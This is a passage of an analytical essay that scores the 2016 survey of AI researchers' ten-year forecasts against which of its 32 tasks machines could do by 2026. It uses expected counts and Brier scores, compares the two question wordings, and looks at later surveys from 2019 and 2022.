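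Bigger laboratories may have had stronger unannounced systems. If so, the task could have become feasible earlier, but it would still count as feasible now. The Putnam task therefore counts as feasible by mid-2026, even though the best documented attempt at the exam itself was too slow.

### A race on two legs

The median respondent gave a 30% chance that within ten years a two-legged robot could beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. On 19 April 2026, a robot made by Honor, a Chinese smartphone company, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, compared with the human record of about 57 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The robot found its own way round the course, while people steered about 60% of the robots in the race by remote control.

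The half-marathon is longer than the survey's five-kilometre race, but the difference probably doesn't matter. WAM's *Humanoid robot shatters human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) gives the robot's average speed as about 25 km/h, or 12 minutes for every five kilometres. Berihu Aregawi took 12 minutes 49 seconds when he set a men's road record for that distance in 2021. Robots can also run faster over shorter distances. Another two-legged robot ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds in August 2026, almost five seconds faster than the human record, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026).

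A world record is a fair stand-in for the fastest humans, though a strict judge could object that the robot never raced them. The robot and the people who ran in Beijing that day used parallel courses of equal length, according to iRunFar's *2026 Beijing E-Town Half Marathon* (2026). One robot fell at the start and another ran into a barrier, so reliability is a concern, but the task requires only one robot that can win.

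The previous year's race shows how much the word "feasible" changes the answer. The task was probably feasible, or very nearly so, in April 2025, even though the winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes, nearly three times as long as the human record and slower than most amateur runners. Honor beat the human record twelve months later, and its representative told reporters that the company had been making humanoid robots for only a year. Anyone judging by demonstrations in April 2025 would have confidently answered no, and if Honor's engineers already expected to succeed, nobody outside the company could have known.

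Laundry is harder to judge. A robot has to fold as well and as fast as the median employee in a clothing shop, and nobody keeps records of how fast such employees fold. ScienceBlog, summarising an annual review of AI progress, puts robots' success rate at roughly 12% on household tasks such as folding laundry and washing dishes. That figure covers a range of chores, so it may understate what a robot built only for folding could do. Folding at a table in a shop is also more like warehouse work than housework. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that robots handle objects reliably when the surroundings are stable and the task is simple, as in warehouses, and less reliably in homes.

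Several companies have released videos of robots folding clothes since 2024, but a company can leave its failures out of a video, and the task also requires folding as fast as a shop employee. Robotics engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a leading laboratory could close the gap in a year. If a laboratory had already reached that speed without disclosing it, the task would count as one machines can do.

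The LEGO task is much more demanding. A robot without specialised hardware must assemble *any* set from the printed instructions, including sets with thousands of small pieces, so one that could build only a few simple models would fall far short. Epoch AI reports that robotic assembly is still mostly confined to the laboratory.

### All 32 tasks

In the table, "yes" means a public result or a published judgement supports the claim that machines can do the whole task as described, or that laboratories were close enough to get there within a year. "No" means a laboratory would probably have had to discover a new method first. "Disputed" covers everything in between, including tasks that were judged a "no" in 2023, when that judgement is too old to settle the matter. The probabilities are the medians AI Impacts gives for the ten-year forecasts in the fixed-years wording.

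| Task | Ten-year median | Levermore, 2023 | Status, 2026 | Source, and what any dispute turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual text, as well as a team of experts | 20% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; the expert standard |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning it only from subtitled films | 30% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; no stated standard of quality |
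| Translate most texts in popular languages as well as an untrained bilingual person | 50% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; age of the verdict |
| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 40% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; unusual requests |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects into new classes | 50% | Yes | Yes | Alexander: done in 2021 |
| Recognise an object in real scenes after one labelled image | 25% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; age of the verdict |
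| Film a scene realistically from a new angle, using a 3D model made from a short video | 50% | Yes | Yes | Alexander: done in 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 65% | Yes | Yes | Alexander: done in 2022 |
| Read aloud so that an expert can't tell the recording from a voice actor's | 50% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; the expert listener |
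| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 5% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; choosing the theorems |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 5% | No | Yes | Axiom; MAA |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 10% | No | No | Alexander: no in 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 70% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; untried combination of methods |
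| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes' play | 25% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; how hard the game is |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 90% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; lack of attempts |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge | 50% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; meaning of "all" |
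| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 40% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; training time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median shop employee | 55% | No | Disputed | ScienceBlog; Epoch AI; speed |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 30% | No | Yes | Associated Press; WAM |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose hardware | 57.5% | No | No | Epoch AI |
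| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 50% | Yes | Disputed | Alexander: done in 2022; how the system learns |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms from examples | 50% | Yes | Yes | Alexander: done in 2021 |
| Answer simple factual questions from the internet better than an expert | 50% | Yes | Yes | Alexander: done in 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions from the internet better than an expert | 50% | Yes | Yes | Alexander: done in 2022 |
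| Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer | 40% | Yes | Yes | Alexander: done in 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 25% | No | Yes | Alexander: done in 2023 |
| Compose and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; "good enough" |
| Produce a song that listeners can't tell from a particular artist's | 60% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; who listens |
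| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 1% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; "good enough" |
| Explain a machine's moves in any game it plays well, to a layman's satisfaction | 30% | Yes | Yes | Alexander: done in 2022 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Yes | Yes | Alexander: done in 2019 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world by experiment | 20% | No | Disputed | Alexander: no in 2023; familiar or unfamiliar laws |

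Of all the survey's tasks, experts gave Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, the highest probability of being achieved within ten years. A machine had still not beaten the best players when Alexander wrote in June 2023, probably because no leading laboratory had seriously tried. The game is ideal for existing methods because each shot has a clear result and a computer can replay a level endlessly. There is therefore a good case that the task was feasible, even though no machine had done it.

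The same argument fails for Go. AI Impacts' description of the task cites an estimate that Lee Sedol, one of the best players ever, had played about 50,000 games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its 2017 program AlphaGo Zero on 4.9 million games against itself, roughly a hundred times as many. To train a program on only as many games as a human plays, a laboratory would need a far more efficient way of learning, which is a research problem rather than a matter of implementation.

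StarCraft falls between the two. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, but it didn't reliably beat the very best, and it received data from the game rather than a video of the screen. DeepMind had also limited how fast it could act, to keep the contest fair. Without that limit, and with a system to read the screen, it might well have met the survey's description, but a judge who wants to see the complete system win would still not count the task as done.

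DeepMind has also come close on the Atari games. Its Agent57 program beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard research set in 2020. Levermore and Alexander still answered no in 2023, which is defensible if "all Atari games" means the hundreds that were sold, but harsh if it means the set researchers use. Machines are further from achieving the 20-minute version. A program called EfficientZero beat the human benchmark on about half of a smaller set in 2021, but it needed two hours of play, six times the allowance. The extra time made this test easier than the survey's, but comparing the program with more practised players than the survey's novices made it harder.

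Whether machines can do two of the creative tasks depends on what "good enough" means. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an act whose music is made with AI, led Billboard's chart of country downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart, so leading it is a much smaller achievement than reaching the Top 40. But sales also depend on promotion and fame, so a song can be good enough for the Top 40 without getting there, and the same is true of novels. *Hurtling through 2026* offers some evidence for scepticism, judging that AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph request into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one. Long fiction may be similarly difficult, although the survey allowed a short story and didn't forbid longer instructions or repeated drafts.

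Other tasks are hard to judge because they restrict how the machine gets its result. By 2023 a sorting program with a learned component was faster than standard ones on a billion numbers. But its designers had supplied the overall method, and the survey's task requires a system that learns to sort without being given the form of the solution. A language model that writes a sorting program doesn't clearly satisfy this either, because its training data included many such programs. A similar objection applies to the Python task, but there "given only" more naturally refers to the instructions than to the model's training data.

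Prior knowledge also complicates the physics task. The survey's example is an agent that experiments with a ball in a game engine and works out Newton's laws. A modern language model can recite those laws without experimenting, so a convincing test would need a world with unfamiliar laws. Translation of a newly discovered language is hard to test for the same reason. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. But those materials included a grammar book and a dictionary, which is more help than the survey allows, and the survey's standard is a team of experts rather than one learner.

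Proving publishable theorems was a much harder task than solving competition problems, because the system had to choose what to prove and succeed routinely. By early 2026 AI systems had proved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but people had posed those problems. A strict judge would want a steady output of machine-chosen theorems accepted by leading journals, which often take more than a year to accept a paper. A generous judge would ask only whether a leading laboratory could have built such a system by mid-2027. It would be rash to rule that out, given how fast AI's mathematical performance rose between the 2025 and 2026 olympiads.

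The main problem with the judgments on translation, one-image recognition, telephone banking and reading aloud is that Levermore and Alexander made them before GPT-4 or just after it. Translation has the easiest standard to meet of the four, since the comparison is with someone who knows both languages but has no skill in translating. It is probably the safest of the disputed tasks to count as feasible.

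### Occupations and HLMI

Grace and colleagues also asked about whole occupations, using the same two wordings. AI Impacts warns against confusing these questions with the ones about tasks, because machines should master a hypothetical occupation called "math researcher" later than the task of doing mathematical research. An occupation contains many tasks, and a machine must do all of them better and more cheaply than a person.

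| Occupation or level | Ten-year median | Status, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 50% | Disputed |
| Retail salesperson | 30% | No |
| Surgeon | 5% | No |
| HLMI | 1% | No |
| AI researcher | 0% | No |

Driverless trucks began carrying commercial freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Someone who defines truck driving as long-distance driving on good roads could say machines can now do it. A strict judge would also require them to handle city streets, bad weather, loading and roadside checks, with evidence that they cost less than a human driver.

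A retail salesperson has to handle goods as well as talk to customers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real shop and café whose AI managers deal with suppliers and paperwork, but the staff are human. Machines are further from being able to do surgery, because most surgical robots still work under a surgeon's control.

Whether machines can now do AI research is more contentious, because the work is done largely on computers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks, but that economic effects remained muted. Success on selected tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a whole job. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in May 2026 the research organisation METR found that a preview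 of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with 80% reliability. Research projects take weeks or months, and researchers also have to decide which ones are worth starting.

HLMI is the easiest of these to settle, because it requires machines to outdo people at *every* task. One clear failure is enough to show that machines haven't reached it, and they clearly fail at assembling whichever LEGO set they are given.

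### The strict and generous counts

A strict count, which includes only the tasks marked yes, gives 12: nine of the 10 tasks that Levermore accepted in 2023 (all except sorting), plus the history essay, the Putnam and the race. Requiring a Putnam win within the exam time and an actual five-kilometre race, which the survey's definition does not, would lower the count to 10.

A generous count adds all 18 disputed tasks and leaves out only LEGO and Go. It is right only if a leading laboratory could have overcome every remaining obstacle in a year. That is easy to believe for translation or Angry Birds, but much less so for laundry or a best-selling novel. The strict count is probably too low, because it leaves out any task for which the public evidence is old or incomplete. By mid-2026, machines could therefore do between 12 and 30 of the 32 tasks.

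## Scoring the 2016 survey's ten-year forecasts

Respondents to the 2016 survey expected machines to master about 13 of its 32 tasks by 2026 if asked in the fixed-years wording, and about 18 if asked in the fixed-probabilities wording. Machines could clearly do 12 of the tasks, or 30 if the disputed ones are included. The experts were therefore too optimistic by the first count and much too cautious by the second.

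Nobody seems to have published a score for these forecasts at the full ten years, so the scores here are new calculations from the medians that AI Impacts published, and anyone can repeat them. The closest work from 2026, Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored much shorter forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that most people, especially superforecasters, had underestimated it.

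### The expected count under each wording

In the fixed-years wording, the expected count is the sum of the median probabilities given for ten years. In the fixed-probabilities wording, the ten-year probability comes from a straight line drawn between the two nearest of the dates given for 10%, 50% and 90%.

For the history essay, the median answers were 2, 7 and 15 years. Ten years is three-eighths of the way from 7 to 15, so the probability is 50% plus three-eighths of 40 points, or 65%. For poker, the median 90% date was 5.5 years away, so the task counts as 90%. For LEGO, the median 50% date was ten years away, so the probability is 50%.

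| Task | Fixed-years wording | Fixed-probabilities wording | Can machines do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a history essay | 25% | 65% | Yes |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | 50% | No |
| Total | 1.5 expected | 2.1 expected | 2 happened |

The Putnam's 10% date was 15 years away, so its ten-year probability has to be estimated. A straight line from zero in 2016 to 10% in 2031 gives about 7% at ten years. Applying the same steps to all 32 tasks gives these totals.

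| Wording | Expected count | Error if machines can do 12 | Error if machines can do 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 12.9 | +0.9 | −17.1 |
| Fixed probabilities | 18.4 | +6.4 | −11.6 |

If the true number is below 13, the experts were too optimistic under both wordings. If it is above 18, they were too cautious under both. If it is between 13 and 18, the respondents given fixed years were too cautious and those given fixed probabilities were too optimistic.

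The strict count is 12. Adding translation alone brings it to 13 and makes the fixed-years error very slightly negative, meaning those forecasts were slightly too cautious. The fixed-probabilities forecasts would be too cautious only if at least seven of the 18 disputed tasks counted. Averaging the two wordings, as Grace and colleagues did, gives an expected count of 15.7, which would be too cautious if at least four disputed tasks counted.

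These sums are approximate. An expected count should add up average probabilities, but AI Impacts published medians, which can be very different. If three people put the chance of a best-selling novel at 1%, 1% and 40%, the median is 1% and the average is 14%. Low medians tend to understate the average, and high medians tend to overstate it. The straight lines are also a guess at what respondents believed between the points they gave. Capping a task at 90% matters little, because only three tasks (grouping images, Angry Birds and poker) were past their 90% date, and treating them as certain would add only 0.3 to the expected count.

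The survey's ten-year forecasts for occupations are little help in judging the experts' accuracy. Under either question wording, the forecasts imply an expected total of about one job that machines could do among truck driver, salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. The actual total is zero or one, depending on whether truck driving counts.

### Why the wording changes the answer

Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent considered either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not to be feasible for AI within ten years, depending on how the question was worded. Only four tasks missed that threshold under both wordings: translating a newly discovered language, proving publishable theorems, matching the best Putnam entrants and writing a best-seller.

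Rounding exaggerates the real difference between the 16 tasks with at least even odds in the fixed-years wording and the 28 in the fixed-probabilities wording. In the fixed-probabilities wording, the median date for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away for 15 tasks. If those medians had been eleven years, the count would have dropped from 28 to 13, though the forecasts would hardly have changed. Nine of the 16 tasks in the fixed-years wording were also at exactly 50%. The expected count is a better summary because a small change in the forecasts changes it only slightly.

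AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently" give later forecasts when asked for the probability in a given year. Levermore checked ten tasks and disagreed. He counted five with later forecasts, three with the same and two with earlier ones, though he misclassified speech transcription. Across all 32 tasks, the fixed-probabilities wording produced a higher ten-year chance for 22, a lower one for four and the same for six. The exceptions include the LEGO task and imitating a particular singer.

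Some of the differences between the two wordings are very large. Respondents asked for a year gave machines an even chance of grouping unfamiliar images by about 2020 and a 90% chance by early 2023. Those asked for a probability gave them only an even chance by 2026. For telephone banking, the ten-year probability was 90% on one wording and 40% on the other. For HLMI, half the sample gave a 50% chance within 40 years and the other half gave 30%.

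The cause is less clear. AI Impacts had seen the same pattern in most of these questions when it asked members of the public, so it isn't peculiar to machine learning researchers. Alexander suspects that many respondents had never thought about the questions and gave whatever timeframe sounded reasonable. The many answers of exactly ten years fit that explanation. Someone with no firm view may say "ten years" when asked for a date but "30%" when asked for a probability.

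The effect doesn't appear in every survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both wordings in a 2024 survey that asked AI researchers and the public when AI systems would have experiences of their own, and found no significant difference between the two wordings. Researchers given the fixed-years wording put the chance at 25% by 2034. Those given the other wording put it at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, which implies about 18% by 2034, so any difference ran the opposite way. Nobody knows how to check whether an AI system is conscious, so the result may not carry over to forecasts about practical tasks such as folding laundry.

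Other changes in how a milestone is described still affect the forecasts. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, a survey from late 2024 still found a 56-year gap between the dates researchers gave for HLMI and for the automation of every occupation, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain it.

### Brier scores for the whole set

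For accuracy, one needs the Brier score,

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the probability for task *i*, *oᵢ* is its outcome and *n* is the number of tasks. For the essay, poker and LEGO in the fixed-years wording, the squared errors are (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56, (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.575 − 0)² = 0.33, which average 0.33. In the fixed-probabilities wording they are 0.12, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The difference comes mostly from the essay.

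The score to beat is 0.25, which a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system.

| Wording | Brier score if machines can do 12 | Brier score if machines can do 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Fixed probabilities | 0.33 | 0.25 |

None of the four scores is noticeably better than 0.25. The truth probably lies between the two counts, and some combinations of them would give the experts better scores. If every disputed task were settled in the forecast's favour, the scores would improve to 0.21 and 0.17. These are limits rather than estimates, because disputed tasks should not be settled according to which verdict helps the forecasters.

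The experts did badly on the strict count mainly because they could not tell which tasks machines would master. In the fixed-years wording, they gave the 12 tasks counted as mastered an average probability of 43%, and the other 20 an average of 39%. In the fixed-probabilities wording, the averages were 58% and 57%. Shuffling those probabilities among the tasks would not have worsened the score on average.

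Sorting the tasks by their fixed-probabilities forecast shows where the trouble lies.

| Ten-year probability | Tasks | Expected | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Telephone banking, grouping images, StarCraft, Angry Birds, half of Atari games after 20 minutes, laundry, sorting, simple factual questions, poker | 8.1 | 3 | 9 |
| 55–65% | Translation, history essay, recognition from one image, Go | 2.4 | 1 | 3 |
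| 50% | Translation from subtitled films, new camera angles, transcription, reading aloud, random games, all Atari games, the race, LEGO, Python, open-ended questions, questions with no definite answer, Top 40 song, imitating an artist, explaining moves, physical laws | 7.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 7–10% | Newly discovered language, theorems, Putnam, best-seller | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |

On the strict count, seven of the 15 tasks that respondents gave a 50% chance were achieved, almost exactly as forecast. Most of the optimism comes from the nine tasks that respondents thought nearly certain. Six of those nine are in dispute: telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test, laundry and sorting. Accepting all six, and no other disputed task, would bring the total to 18 and remove nearly all of the optimism.

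### What three more years changed

The forecasts looked better in 2023, when Levermore scored the fixed-probabilities answers at 5.5 years. He estimated that the experts had expected about 9 successes, and he found 10, which gave them a Brier score of 0.21. He rounded each probability down to the nearest point that respondents had given, so a task with a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10 years counted as 10%. He worried that this was unfair to the experts, but it made little difference. Interpolating linearly between the points instead gives an expected count of 9.2 and a Brier score of 0.22.

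The verdict on a single task affected the score more. The first version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gave a score of 0.19, before he changed his mind about two tasks. Changing the StarCraft verdict had no effect, because he had counted that forecast as 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 either way. The whole change in the score came from the other task, explaining a machine's moves in computer games. He had counted that forecast as 10%, so changing the verdict from failure to success raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81.

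Levermore then tested whether the forecasts would have scored better if every predicted wait had been longer or shorter. Multiplying the waits by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, and dividing them by 1.2 worsened it to 0.24. Larger changes worsened it further. He concluded that the experts were about right on the pace of progress. Repeating his test at ten years, with linear interpolation between the points, gives a different result.

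| Change to every date | Levermore, 2023 | Ten years, 12 achieved | Ten years, 30 achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times as soon | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The experts' original dates no longer score best. Later dates would have scored better if machines can do 12 tasks (the strict count), and earlier dates would have scored better if they can do 30. The result on the strict count changed because the expected number of successes doubled from 9 to 18 between 5.5 and 10 years after the survey, while the number of clear successes rose only from 10 to 12.

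Levermore also tested whether the experts knew which tasks AI would manage first. He shuffled their forecasts among the tasks once and got a score of 0.31, much worse than the 0.21 for the original forecasts. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, so his shuffle exaggerated the gap, but the original forecasts still scored better than that average. By 2026, on the strict count, they no longer had this advantage.

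Alexander compared dates rather than probabilities. By his count, six tasks had arrived before the median 50% date and six were late, with "no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism". The dates in his table support the six early arrivals but show at least seven late tasks. Sorting and simple factual questions each came a year late, and five tasks were overdue: telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test and laundry. The difference of one is trivial, but a more serious problem is that 15 tasks had a median date of 2026, so in June 2023 they could have arrived early but could not yet be late. All six early arrivals came from those 15.

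The other nine have since come due. The race was achieved in 2026, roughly on time, but the other eight have still not been achieved on the strict count. On that count, an updated version of Alexander's comparison has 7 tasks early, 3 on time, 19 late or overdue, and 3 not due until 2036 or later. The seventh early task is the Putnam, achieved about 25 years before its forecast date. The forecasts looked balanced in 2023 and now lean clearly towards optimism, but only if the disputed tasks are failures. If most of them are successes, they can't be sorted into early and late, because nobody knows when they became feasible.

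### Errors by field

The fixed-years answers are the obvious ones to check for large errors that cancel out, because their error on the strict count is only +0.9. The grouping of tasks in the table is a judgement (explaining a machine's moves could belong with games instead of language), and several groups contain very few tasks.

| Field | Tasks | Expected, fixed years | Expected, fixed probabilities | Strict count | Generous count |
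|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and speech | 12 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6 | 12 |
| Games | 7 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Coding | 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Music | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 |

On the strict count, the fixed-years error is small because larger errors in different fields largely cancelled out. The experts expected 3.9 too many successes in games, robotics and music, and 2.9 too few in language, images, and mathematics and physics. There was little or no cancelling in the other combinations, because the fixed-probabilities answers were too high in nearly every field on the strict count, and both sets of answers were too low in every field on the generous count.

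Games account for more of the optimism than any other field. Respondents who gave probabilities expected machines to master between three and four of the seven games, but poker is the only one that machines have indisputably mastered. AI's famous results in 2016 came from games. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey, and it would have been natural to expect machines to master the next few games quickly. The large laboratories later put most of their effort into language models, so part of the apparent optimism may reflect a shortage of evidence about whether machines can master the remaining games.

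Levermore had judged by 2023 that AI was ahead of the forecasts in text generation and coding and behind them in games and robotics. Language is still ahead in the fixed-years wording, with six clear successes against 4.5 expected, but in the fixed-probabilities wording the experts were almost exactly right. The survey can't show much about coding because it has only two coding tasks, and one is disputed. Its questions covered writing quicksort, a standard textbook method for sorting a list, but not the large software projects that AI systems now work on.

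The robotics average combines forecasts that were too high with forecasts that were too low. Respondents who named probabilities gave the race 30% and laundry 55%, which is the wrong order if machines still can't do laundry. They gave LEGO the highest probability of the three, 57.5%, though it is the task robots are furthest from doing.

The experts were too cautious on both wordings and both counts only for mathematics and physics. This is limited evidence and does not prove bias. Two of the three tasks had a fixed-years median of 5%, and the chance that at least one of two such events happens is about 10% if the outcomes are independent. But forecasters were also too cautious about mathematics over shorter periods. Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and it had solved 94% by September 2026. He also reports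 that the median respondent to a December 2024 survey of AI researchers did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054. Less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced an apparent solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though mathematicians have yet to validate it formally. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a milder case, in which a January prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year had become doubtful by the summer.

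### When one advance settles many tasks

According to the judges Alexander cites, ChatGPT alone could do five of the 32 tasks. If OpenAI had released it four years later, the experts' forecasts would have looked much more optimistic in 2023.

If the outcomes were independent, the variance of the number of successes would be the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, which is about 6 on either wording. The standard deviation would be about 2.5, so the number of successes would usually fall within 5, or two standard deviations, of the expected count. If the tasks instead succeeded or failed together in groups of five, the variance would be about five times as large. Two standard deviations would then be about 11, and the number of successes could be that far from the expected count even if the forecasts had no bias.

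On the strict count, the fixed-probabilities error is +6.4. That would be good evidence of an upward bias if the tasks were independent, but chance could easily produce it if they came in groups of five. The fixed-years error of +0.9 is not evidence of bias on either assumption. On the generous count, the errors of −17.1 and −11.6 are outside the range expected from chance even with groups of five, though −11.6 is only just outside it. So a true number near 30 would be fairly strong evidence of caution, while one near 12 would be weak evidence of optimism. Nobody knows how large the groups are, and a general advance in language models could have helped with far more than five tasks.

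### Tasks that machines can't do yet

Until machines master a task, only the minimum error of its forecast is known. If they still can't beat the best Angry Birds players, the 50% date of 2020 is at least six years too early, but the final error could be seven years or thirty.

Leaving such tasks out and scoring only those with a known date makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. Among the 12 tasks in the strict count, the median task arrived four years before its 50% date in the fixed-probabilities wording. Across all 32 tasks, however, 19 are late or overdue, so the median task is late. It would still be late if the three tasks not yet due all arrived early.

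Counting only the 12 successes is misleading for probabilities too. The fixed-years medians for those tasks add up to 5.2, which makes the experts look too cautious. But any forecast below 100% would look too cautious for a task chosen because it succeeded. With all 32 tasks included, the error is +0.9.

Expected counts and Brier scores at a fixed date avoid this problem because they score every task, whether or not machines have managed it. But they ignore how late an overdue task is. In the fixed-probabilities wording, Angry Birds was due in 2020 and reading aloud in 2026, and the strict count treats both as failures.

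## Comparing repeated surveys of AI researchers

Scoring the 2016 survey requires judging whether machines have mastered tasks such as laundry and Angry Birds. Asking the same questions again a few years later provides a check that doesn't require those judgments. Suppose experts say in 2016 that machines will master some task in 2030. If they learn nothing new by 2022, they should still say 2030, which is now eight years away instead of fourteen. If they say 2036, which is again fourteen years away, their answer probably reflects how long a wait sounds reasonable more than anything they know about the task.

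But forecasters also learn from years that pass without success. If they give machines a 7% chance of mastering a task each year, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after nine to ten years. If machines still can't do the task six years later, the 50% point is again nine to ten years away, so the forecasters are right to postpone the date by six years. On the same assumption, machines should have mastered about 35% of such tasks in those six years. Sensible forecasters can therefore keep postponing the dates for tasks that remain undone, but not for tasks that machines have already mastered.

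### The 2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent in autumn 2019 to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of the 84 who replied, 49 could be matched to their earlier forecasts of HLMI. The wording of that question had not changed. As a group, these 49 people gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second. The date moved 14 years later in little more than three years, whereas it would have moved only about three years if they had expected the same wait as before. With so few people, however, the change was not statistically significant.

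The researchers also surveyed a new sample of conference authors, 296 of whom gave usable forecasts. Zhang and colleagues combined each sample's answers by the same method and got a date of 2060 for the new respondents and 2058 for those from 2016. This similarity is weaker evidence that forecasts were stable than it appears, because the new sample had an easier definition. Machines had to outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than do every task better and more cheaply than people. With the original definition, the new respondents might have given a later date, as the 49 did.

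By contrast, the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 individual tasks that Zhang and colleagues compared, including writing a best-selling novel (about 25 years earlier) and the Putnam competition (29 years earlier). The 2019 wording for these tasks was stricter, since a laboratory had to have achieved the task and made it public, whereas in 2016 the task only had to be feasible. A stricter standard should produce later dates, so the change of wording can't explain the earlier ones.

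Researchers in 2019 therefore expected machines to do many particular tasks sooner, but did not expect HLMI sooner. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for HLMI. For example, someone who expected machines to write novels early was not noticeably more likely to expect HLMI early. This is odd if people forecast HLMI by considering what machines would have to learn first.

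In the early results, the forecasts leaned slightly towards optimism. By the start of 2022, the 2019 respondents' forecasts implied 1.65 successes, and Zhang and colleagues counted one. For the 2016 respondents, the figures were 3.92 and two. Chance could easily explain both differences.

### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, putting the same questions to researchers who had published at the same two conferences. About 740 people answered. When Alexander scored their forecasts a year later, AI had achieved nine tasks earlier than the median date respondents gave for a 50% chance of success, and none later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon.

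Three of the nine had happened before the survey began.

| Task | Achieved, by Alexander's verdict | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar images | 2021 | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |

Respondents may have taken these for trick questions, assuming that nobody would ask about something machines could already do, and so judged the tasks harder than they were. Alexander checked this explanation against five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had publicly done these in the summer of 2022, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick. They still put the tasks roughly four to ten years away, when the right answer by the survey's definition of feasible was zero.

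Respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which machines would master tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2. Respondents expected machines to master Angry Birds first, but they still had not done so in 2023.

The score of nine to nil still exaggerates how cautious they were. No forecast could have been late when Alexander wrote in 2023, because the earliest median date, for Angry Birds, was 2024. (His verdicts also differ between his tables. He marks two more tasks, accented speech and new camera angles, as achieved when he scores the 2016 survey but not when he scores the 2022 one. Consistent verdicts would give eleven early.)

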